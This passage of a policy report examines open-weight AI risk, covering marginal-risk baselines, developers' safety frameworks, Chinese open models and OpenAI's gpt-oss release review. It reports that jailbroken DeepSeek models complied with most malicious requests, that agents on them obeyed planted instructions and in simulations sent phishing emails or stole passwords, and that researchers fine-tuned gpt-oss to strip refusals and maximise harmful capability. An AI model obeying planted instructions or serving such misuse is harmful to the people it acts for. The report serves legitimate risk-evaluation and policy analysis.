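or, in other words, if D is less than nine times B. Better tests can change the 10%. But someone who thinks D is a thousand times B would want the chance of danger to be below about 1 in 1,000, while someone who thinks it is only twice B would accept anything up to 1 in 3.

Irreversibility is a good reason to ask more of developers who publish weights, since they can later correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken release. It isn't decisive, because a later release can't restore the benefits people missed while the weights were withheld. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers open models only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks effectively. This puts the burden of proof on developers without requiring certainty, but people can still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

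### Rare catastrophes and frequent harms

Suppose a release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths, which is the average over many imaginary repetitions of the same year, is

10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 a year

But the chance of ten years without such an attack is 0.9999¹⁰, or 99.9%. Misuse records for that decade would almost certainly look the same as if the release had added no risk. Excluding a risk of this size with 95% confidence from a clean record alone would take about 30,000 years of observation.

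This is a problem for both sides, because a clean record cannot show that such a risk is low, even to someone who has overestimated it. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is one death a year.

Researchers therefore have to build the estimate from parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to break an attack into steps, use historical frequencies and case studies to estimate each step as it would be without AI, have experts check the estimates, and work out how much a language model changes them. This works best for crimes with a long history, such as ordinary hacking. An engineered pandemic has no comparable record, so the estimate depends much more on the experts' judgment.

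A release that causes 1,000 deaths every year through something mundane, such as bad medical advice, has the same expected death toll as this one. Some people would consider the possible catastrophe worse because society might never recover. Others would give priority to the 1,000 people who will certainly die, and distrust a probability that nobody can check. People also have to weigh deaths against other harms. The best-documented damage from open models is fake sexual imagery, which rarely causes deaths, and no trial can establish how many of its victims are equivalent to one death.

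### Loss of control, and how long to keep counting

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, leaves loss of control off its list of risks, as Kapoor's paper did. The two organisations say they omitted it because there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk compared with keeping a model closed, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

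That is another decision about the burden of proof, even though it sounds neutral, because in practice a risk missing from the list counts as zero. The arguments for a higher figure are at least plausible. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, from February 2026, points out that a company's control over its own models does nothing about open models that other people run with few or no defences. Williams's team adds that such risks can accumulate. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second such model nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and two escaped models might exchange code. None of this is the kind of evidence that Concordia AI and Z.ai require, and it may be impossible to get such evidence safely.

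The period also matters. If another developer would have published an equally capable model eight months later, the release that adds 1,000 expected deaths a year adds about 667 in total, because it only brings the danger forward by eight months. If nobody else would have published one, the release adds 1,000 every year for as long as the weights remain useful to attackers, or 10,000 over a decade.

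The yearly figure would also change, because people can fine-tune old weights with new methods or connect them to better tools, and vaccines and software defences may improve. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to test again after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. That is sensible, but if a new test goes badly, the developer can't recall the copies people already have. An analyst who counts only the first year leaves out most of what distinguishes a release of weights from a closed launch.

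### Comparing risk with dispersed power

The letter Microsoft (2026) published in defence of open weights treats concentration as a risk in itself, partly because closed models can be breached, be misused or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Concordia AI and Z.ai instead list dispersing power as a benefit of openness, alongside transparency, research and wider adoption.

Whether concentrated power counts as a risk or dispersed power counts as a benefit can change the verdict on a release. If concentration counts as a risk, a release that reduces it could have a marginal risk below zero. But many proposed rules set a limit on risk that no benefit can override, so dispersed power may never be considered if it counts as a benefit. Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, a developer suspends the release of any model that crosses a "red line", even if the release would free many people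 from dependence on a few suppliers.

Even someone who measures danger and independence on the same scale must decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Marta and Idris, the imaginary pair who agreed on every fact about a release, disagreed about how much danger to accept in order to free firms and hospitals from dependence on three suppliers. Economists can measure prices and market shares, but they can't use them to work out how many expected deaths a more equal distribution of power is worth. The risk may also fall on people who don't gain independence, since a pandemic would reach countries that had no say in the release.

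Restrictions have their own drawbacks. The February 2026 essay describes open models as one of the few checks on the power of AI companies. Its author can find no proposal for dealing with dangerous open models except something like global surveillance, and fears that too. If enforcement required surveillance on that scale, the restrictions might concentrate power more than the AI companies do. A ban on new releases above a certain capability would need much less surveillance, though it would not remove the models people already have.

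### Does the framework only describe?

Defenders of the marginal-risk framework can reply that it describes risk and leaves the decision to others. Kapoor's team made this point, and the framework's final step is to state the assumptions. An analyst could publish every row of the table above and let readers choose. Some kind of comparison is also unavoidable, because without it people would blame models for crimes that would have happened anyway.

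This defence is sound for an analysis that states all its choices, but many analyses don't. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they didn't consistently specify which baseline they used. NTIA built the comparison with existing open models into its definition of marginal risk.

Marginal risk can also turn from a description into a decision rule. OpenAI relied partly on a comparison with existing models when it decided to release gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel called that standard "a moving target". When a developer announces that a model adds little risk, most readers will take this to mean that the model is safe to release, which may be true but doesn't follow from the measurement alone.

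### When a rival's model justifies weaker safeguards

The leading developers have written such comparisons into their safety frameworks, the documents in which they say which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards. In October 2025, Williams's team found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Such comparisons could let a company weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones.

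Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to lower its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower them if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised to press the US government for regulation.

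OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. According to its *Updating our preparedness framework*, the company would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's version concerns protection against theft. The company may guard a model's weights less closely if models with similar abilities are already publicly available under weaker security. Microsoft measures what its models add to existing tools, and explicitly counts open-weight models among those tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Microsoft for making its assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

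Meta's February 2025 framework set the most demanding test for calling a model dangerous. A model reached the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies publish equally dangerous models, neither model is critical. Williams's team compares this reasoning to a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet in some jurisdictions a court would hold all the operators liable.

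The companies' argument is strongest for a skilled attacker who already has an equally capable open-weight model and would gain nothing from a closed one. Other attackers may not know about the open model, may lack the hardware to run it, or may do more damage by using both. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. If poor safeguards seriously harm one user in 100,000, a rival with a million users harms ten people, and a company with 50 million users that copies those safeguards harms 500 more.

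Open-weight models could easily trigger these clauses, since anyone can remove their safeguards. If a closed developer responds to an open release by weakening its own safeguards, the next open-weight developer can compare its model with a less protected closed one, which makes the open model's marginal risk look smaller. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this process, but a company can stay slightly more protective than the weakest competitor and still weaken its safeguards a great deal.

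Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went further by dropping the company's earlier commitment to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

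This argument relies on a prediction about rivals and a judgment that a company may contribute to an unacceptable total risk if abstaining would make things worse. Someone could accept the prediction and still think it wrong to take part. *marginal risk is bs* adds that normalizing this reasoning undermines cooperation, and that developers should instead agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks. It also points out that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's share of the risk should be only about three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total chance of a catastrophe were 10%, an equal share for each of ten developers would still be 1%.

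The research centre GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judging honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company would not keep. Anthropic's new policy is also useful in the dispute over baselines because, for one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, it compares Anthropic's models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The measured danger therefore does not shrink when rivals release new models. Anthropic must also publish regular reports on overall risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that these should be candid about models that pose an absolute risk but add little marginal risk. Readers who reject the company's reasons for continuing would then at least know the size of the risk.

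### Tiered release and proportional evaluation

Several recent proposals are meant to settle such choices before anyone knows which model they will affect. Özcan and colleagues want release conditions to become stricter as models become more capable. In future, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes.

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai is more detailed. An open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, plus an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model that matches them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. Developers would also place each model in one of three zones.

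| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after malicious modification | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra protection | Restrict the release or stage it |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend the release |

Concordia AI and Z.ai state several of their value judgments openly. They want developers to assume that a well-resourced attacker will modify the model, and to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and ask developers to review the cumulative trend. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it has proposed limits on its own business, though it also helped decide how strict those limits would be.

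The weakest part of the framework is that the testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. If those models improve quickly, an open-weight model that would have needed an outside audit in January might need only a simplified evaluation in December, though it would be just as useful to a terrorist. The red lines should limit this problem because they describe outcomes rather than how a model compares with others. But the framework relies on "holistic judgment" to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

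Another judgment is how much testing is worth the burden it imposes. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations under the EU's AI Act should provide meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. For open-weight models, too little testing is currently the more obvious problem. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) argues that existing practices, designed largely for closed models, miss risks specific to open ones. It proposes a numbered set of better approaches and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled approaches 1 to 4, and most fulfilled none.

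So the developers of most of these families have probably not published enough to calculate marginal risk properly under any baseline. Some of the missing evidence would come from tests in which evaluators tamper with a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that these tests take a lot of computing power and that there are thousands of models to evaluate. Requiring them for every release would hurt small developers most, which is a practical argument for reserving them for the most capable models.

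## 2025: DeepSeek, Qwen and the argument from national competition

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to Congress, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that R1 temporarily cut the American lead over Chinese developers from 18 months to 6. R1 was competitive with American models on mathematics tests but weaker on tests of science and general reasoning.

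Much of the excitement was about cost, because V3, the model underneath R1, was widely reported to have cost only about $5 million to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that people were overreacting, since DeepSeek probably had around 50,000 advanced chips and the cost of reaching a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build such a model. He called the availability of the weights mostly "a red herring".

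The release of R1's weights mattered a great deal to the dispute because, once anyone could download them, an American developer that withheld a model of the same quality did little to limit access to those capabilities.

### How far Chinese models spread

DeepSeek got most of the attention, but the Qwen models, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, spread further. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 open language models.

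| Developers based in | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

China passed the United States in late July 2025. By March 2026 Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama. Qwen was the starting point for 69% of new derivative models (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions) in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

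These counts are rough because a download is any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night counts each time, while a company that serves millions of customers from one copy counts once. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the counts are better evidence of which models programmers build on than of which ones could help a terrorist. Lambert also campaigns for American open models, but other data show the same trend. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

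Chinese developers had taken the lead in quality before R1. On Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, V3 became the highest-rated open model in December 2024. By August 2025 the top ten open models there were all Chinese.

Most of the capable open-weight models were still Chinese in September 2026, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter that August, open or closed, seven were Chinese open-weight models, according to a Mozilla report cited in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026). *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that even among OpenRouter's American users, 60% of requests, measured by the amount of text, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The true share may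 be higher, because OpenRouter doesn't record use by companies that run models on their own hardware.

### From "should anyone release this?" to "whose models will the world use?"

Eleven days after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman about releasing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that this was not the company's highest priority (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He also said that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). His answer did not mention misuse, which had been OpenAI's main public reason for withholding GPT-2.

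On 23 July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, whose text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan made the familiar arguments for open models about start-ups, confidential data and academic research. It also said that open models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value", and that America needed leading open models "founded on American values".

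AEI, a conservative think tank, called this one of the plan's most striking departures from the Biden administration. The recommendation had changed less than the reasons for it, since NTIA had also recommended no restrictions under Biden. But NTIA had based that advice on evidence of marginal risk and wanted officials to watch for warning signs. The new plan did call for CAISI to evaluate AI for national security risks, but its section on open models listed no finding that would count against a release and left the decision about whether to release a model to its developer. The plan assigned NTIA to persuade small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

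The plan offered researchers and start-ups better access to computing power, but its measures on open models included no funding to train one. Lambert thought America needed to pay for that training. In August 2025 he launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*. The project called for at least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips to concentrate on open models. He counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one.

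Lambert's main concern was research, because scientists need models whose inner workings they can examine, and American academics were doing much of their work on new training methods with Qwen. He expected the country that supplied these models to gain "soft power", as the builders of open-source software had. He also worried about censorship and hidden security flaws in Chinese models, and compared their low prices to China's past sales of subsidised exports below cost.

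### Would others release anyway?

The argument from national competition is roughly that if American developers withhold their model weights, Chinese developers will release theirs anyway. Criminals will then have much the same models either way, and everyone else will build on Chinese technology instead of American technology. The argument combines a prediction about what Chinese developers will do with a preference for American influence.

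The accuracy of the prediction depends on which model the American developer is considering publishing. In 2025, a model no better than DeepSeek's or Qwen's already had a substitute, so withholding it would have protected almost nobody. But Anthropic tested R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1, and judged it about six months behind the American frontier in most areas. If Anthropic had published the weights of its newest model that month, it would have given everyone those abilities roughly six months early. That is enough time for software companies to fix many flaws, but a short time to prepare for a new pathogen.

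A substitute also has to be acceptable to the person using it. In May 2025 Lambert wrote, in a post quoted by Willison, that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own computers, because the models came from China. Nobody can rule out by inspecting the weights that a model will insert security holes into the code it writes. Criminals presumably care less about this. A cautious bank would therefore gain a lot from an American model of the same quality, while a fraudster who could already use the Chinese one would gain very little. This strengthens the case for publishing the American model.

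The reception of OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, suggests there was unmet demand. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. By this measure, the larger version of gpt-oss had 19 times as many downloads after a week and 20 times as many after six months. By 2026, however, large American companies were less reluctant to use Chinese models. A joint investigation published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) examined their use at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

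The prediction also depends partly on what Americans do. Amodei said DeepSeek's ability to keep up would depend on how many chips it could get. Clark told Congress that DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The House investigation found that much of China's apparent progress rested on distillation of American models. Distillation requires only a model's answers, so keeping the weights private does not prevent it. If these accounts are right, an American government that wanted to delay Chinese open models would achieve more by controlling access to chips and blocking the fraudulent accounts used for distillation than by stopping American releases.

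Chinese companies might also stop publishing model weights. Amodei observed that companies often give up open weights when they need to make a profit, and Meta, which had led American open-weight releases, later pulled back from them. The House committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. But nearly two years after R1, Chinese developers were still publishing strong models, so the prediction that they would continue had held up well.

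Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall. An agreement between governments might be one, since his argument would be weaker if other countries restricted such models too. Amodei thought an agreement with China was worth attempting but doubted it would work. He thought two rival superpowers would restrain themselves only if someone produced compelling evidence that AI was a danger to both, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first task should be to produce it.

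### What American influence is worth

Even if the prediction is entirely correct, it shows only that withholding a model would be pointless. Publishing the model needs a separate reason, which in the Action Plan was partly American influence.

People who think a democracy should shape the technology other countries rely on have a reason to want this, and the contents of Chinese models partly support their view. But other governments may see American influence as a problem too. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that countries worried about their sovereignty may prefer a downloadable Chinese model to a contract with an American supplier. This is similar to the old argument for decentralisation, but here it favours China.

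The two values can also lead American supporters of open weights to different conclusions. Someone who supports open weights to spread power would be glad to see strong models from a dozen countries, but someone who supports them to spread American influence would be disappointed. The second person might even switch to supporting closed models if those spread American influence better.

It is unclear how much political influence a country gains by publishing a model. The United States would have far less control over a foreign hospital that had downloaded an American model than over one that rented access. It would keep a subtler influence, because people learn to use the model, build tools for it and inherit some of its assumptions. Download counts measure a model's popularity, but not how much political advantage that popularity brings.

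Hedlin wants American leadership for a different reason. He thinks it would make open models safer, because American researchers are better placed to remove dangerous abilities from them and to develop safeguards that are hard to strip out. He argues that the researchers should share these methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. But a criminal will choose whichever model is least protected, so a safer American model prevents little harm while an equally capable Chinese one lacks the same protection. His plan therefore depends heavily on Chinese developers adopting the methods.

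### What the tests of DeepSeek found

The risks of R1 received less attention than its Chinese origin. Anthropic tests whether models will provide information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quotes Amodei as saying that DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

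Clark gave Congress less dramatic numbers for R1-0528. Anthropic asked it 24 expert-level bioweapons questions that specialists had rated as concerning, and it refused 4. Two of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, so they also failed to refuse about half. Clark reported that DeepSeek's R1 models lacked abilities that would create materially new national security risks.

Refusal counts are a poor measure of an open-weight model's marginal risk because users can train the refusals away. Clark's answers to Congress also included no uplift trial. The refusal test is better evidence that DeepSeek had taken few precautions, which is a reason to worry about its future models.

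The US government published its own evaluation on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
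- When evaluators used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- AI agents running on that model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or stole passwords.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

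Most of this is useful to a company choosing a supplier. For example, a business that lets an AI agent read its email should care a lot about planted instructions. But comparing Chinese models with American ones does not measure marginal risk. The 20% gap suggests that DeepSeek added little for a hacker who could already use the best American models, but we can't tell from it how much DeepSeek added for a hacker whom American companies had blocked. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded from the results that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

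Some Chinese readers had already concluded that American safety warnings were a cover for competition. After Amodei's interview, one commentator warned against people who used AI safety as a shield for "technological hegemony", in a post translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so there is good reason to want someone else to repeat its tests. CAISI's results on malicious requests were consistent with Anthropic's, but CAISI is part of the US government, which has its own interest in the outcome.

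### Rivalry as a reason to share less

Other Americans drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Nine days after R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley, who had criticised Meta over LLaMA in 2023, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill, which did not become law, would have banned Americans from exporting AI technology to China or importing it from there. Read broadly, it would have banned them from downloading R1 or publishing weights that people in China could download.

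Representative Haley Stevens asked Clark whether Congress should consider licensing open models when national security was at stake. She said DeepSeek had adapted models like R1 from American open-source systems, particularly Llama. This was mostly wrong, since R1 was built on DeepSeek's own V3, although DeepSeek also published a smaller version based on Llama. Clark did not take up the idea of licensing and recommended that the government be able to test all leading models, open or closed. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration also worried about China benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

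Amodei had the most careful version of this view. He did not want China to get a very powerful model through either theft or release, but saw little to worry about if it got a less powerful one. He wanted a lead partly for safety, for much the same reason as Bostrom, since a country two years ahead could spend six months making its models safe and still be in front.

Amodei's and Lambert's positions conflict less than they seem to. In 2025 China had little to learn from an American open model that was worse than Qwen, so Amodei's worry did not apply to such a model. But Lambert wanted American open models to compete at the frontier, where the worry would apply. He welcomed the Action Plan for recognising that the benefits of open models far outweighed "the current measured risks", a phrase that leaves room for him to change his mind if later measurements differ.

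By late 2026 the case for releasing more open models was winning in Washington, despite a proposal that year to ban Chinese models. In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that developing more open models was key to competing with China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). The Open-Source AI Leadership Act advanced in Congress the same month and is meant to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The House investigation's first group of recommendations, published in November, was headed "Build the American Alternative".

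## August 2025: How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Until then, developers of open models had mostly estimated misuse risk by how often the released version refused harmful requests. Before release, OpenAI instead estimated the worst case by fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable of harm as possible.

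### Two delays and several motives

The larger model has 117 billion parameters, about 78 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and runs on a single high-end Nvidia chip. The smaller one has 21 billion and fits on a good laptop. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, on reasoning tests.

Altman announced the plan on 31 March 2025, two months after he wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history. In June he postponed the release because of an unexpected technical breakthrough, according to ActuIA. In July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo. His colleague Aidan Clark made the same point, writing "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI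 delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

OpenAI said that open models would help small organisations and poorer countries that could not afford closed ones, and let companies keep confidential data on their own computers. It also wanted to expand "democratic AI rails", and Altman hoped the world would build on American technology. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called the release a strategic response to open competitors, especially Chinese ones. The release revealed few of OpenAI's secrets, because the company had reportedly built the models only from publicly known components.

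At the launch, OpenAI declined to compare the general abilities of gpt-oss with those of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, even though its safety case depended on comparing their dangerous abilities.

### What worst-case fine-tuning found

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The budget is generous, since training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. The attacker therefore mainly lacks expertise.

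The researchers made one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for hacking, neither of which refused dangerous requests. They gave the biology version extra training on biological problems and web searches, and the hacking version extra training on security puzzles. They then asked whether either version reached "High" capability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

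OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so o3 was a convenient comparison. In July, it had already treated a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with existing open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
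| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | Worse | Clearly better |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 20% | Worse | No clear difference |

The fine-tuned model beat the experts only on the long answers. On the test of practical knowledge, experts would score 80% if they answered by majority vote. Every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, a score that only about a fifth of individual experts exceeded, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Whether the model was "better than experts" on this test therefore depended on how OpenAI combined the experts' answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that the best models, open and closed, were within five points of the 80% score.

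SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access.

The comparison with other open models was uneven because Wallace's team did not fine-tune those models and mostly tested them without web access, so it probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. When the team tested the ordinary gpt-oss without web access, an existing open model scored at or near its level on most tests. The existing models may also have been more dangerous than the tests showed, since nobody had trained them to be as harmful as possible.

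Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking ability. It scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model could complete a simulated attack on a network unaided. Most failures came from poor time management or giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking itself. Wallace's team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could tolerate hundreds of failures, but that many failed attempts to break into a live system would probably attract attention.

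OpenAI defines High capability in biology by whether a model can help novices, but Wallace's team tested no novices, and most of its biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Testing this way may have made the model look more dangerous than it was. In a laboratory trial that Active Site ran that summer, models with excellent test scores gave novices little help.

Other weaknesses in the testing could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The team had fairly little specialist data, used simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI had also roughly halved its use of several biology datasets, but this seems to have achieved little, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training included no such cut.

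### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, updated a virology test and created another test based on unpublished procedures, so no model could have found the answers online.

METR, which made 17 of the recommendations, later described the process in a post and explained why ProtocolQA mattered so much (METR, 2025). The closed model o3 had already beaten experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model that also beat them on ProtocolQA might have counted as High. An early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

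OpenAI wanted the reviewers to make only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to an unpublished draft. METR did so and said that its conclusions had not changed.

METR's most important request was for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first replied that it decided through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. If it did set them in advance, this was an improvement on 2019, when it never specified what result would stop the release of GPT-2. But outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds or whether OpenAI kept to them.

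### From the results to a release

OpenAI based its decision on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the company's best training methods had not achieved this. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, though Wallace's team wrote that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability.

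OpenAI's model card does not explain what the company would have done if the answers to these questions had conflicted. It also does not define "significantly", so another developer could apply the same rule to the same scores and keep the weights private.

OpenAI had mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, but while testing was still under way, other developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. The measured marginal risk therefore fell during the review, although gpt-oss itself was no less dangerous.

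Wallace's team gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company cannot intervene once weights are public. For the same reason, whatever small risk gpt-oss added is permanent.

Özcan and colleagues, who called OpenAI's standard a moving target, also objected that its framework is internal and that nobody outside the company had to agree. They added that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Such releases make the moving-target problem worse, because a developer that publishes without testing still raises the baseline for one that tests carefully.

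The objection to a moving baseline applies to OpenAI's second question but less to its first. A long series of small increases would eventually reach High, and OpenAI should then stop the next release under the first question. Wallace's team warned about such a series and expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. But this protection works only if OpenAI keeps its threshold fixed, and since April 2025 its framework had allowed it to relax safeguards after a rival's release.

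The objection about oversight is harder to answer. OpenAI chose the reviewers, set their terms and could ignore their advice. In OpenAI's defense, no law required more and most developers of open models did less, but one company still decided how much permanent risk everyone else would bear.

### GPT-2 and gpt-oss compared

| | GPT-2, 2019 | gpt-oss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | Biological weapons made by novices, and serious cyberattacks |
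| Evidence gathered | Surveys of readers, detection tests, partners' research and nine months of watching for misuse | Tests of deliberately dangerous versions before release |
| Baseline | OpenAI's smaller versions and other groups' copies | o3 and open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI, after outsiders reviewed its methods |

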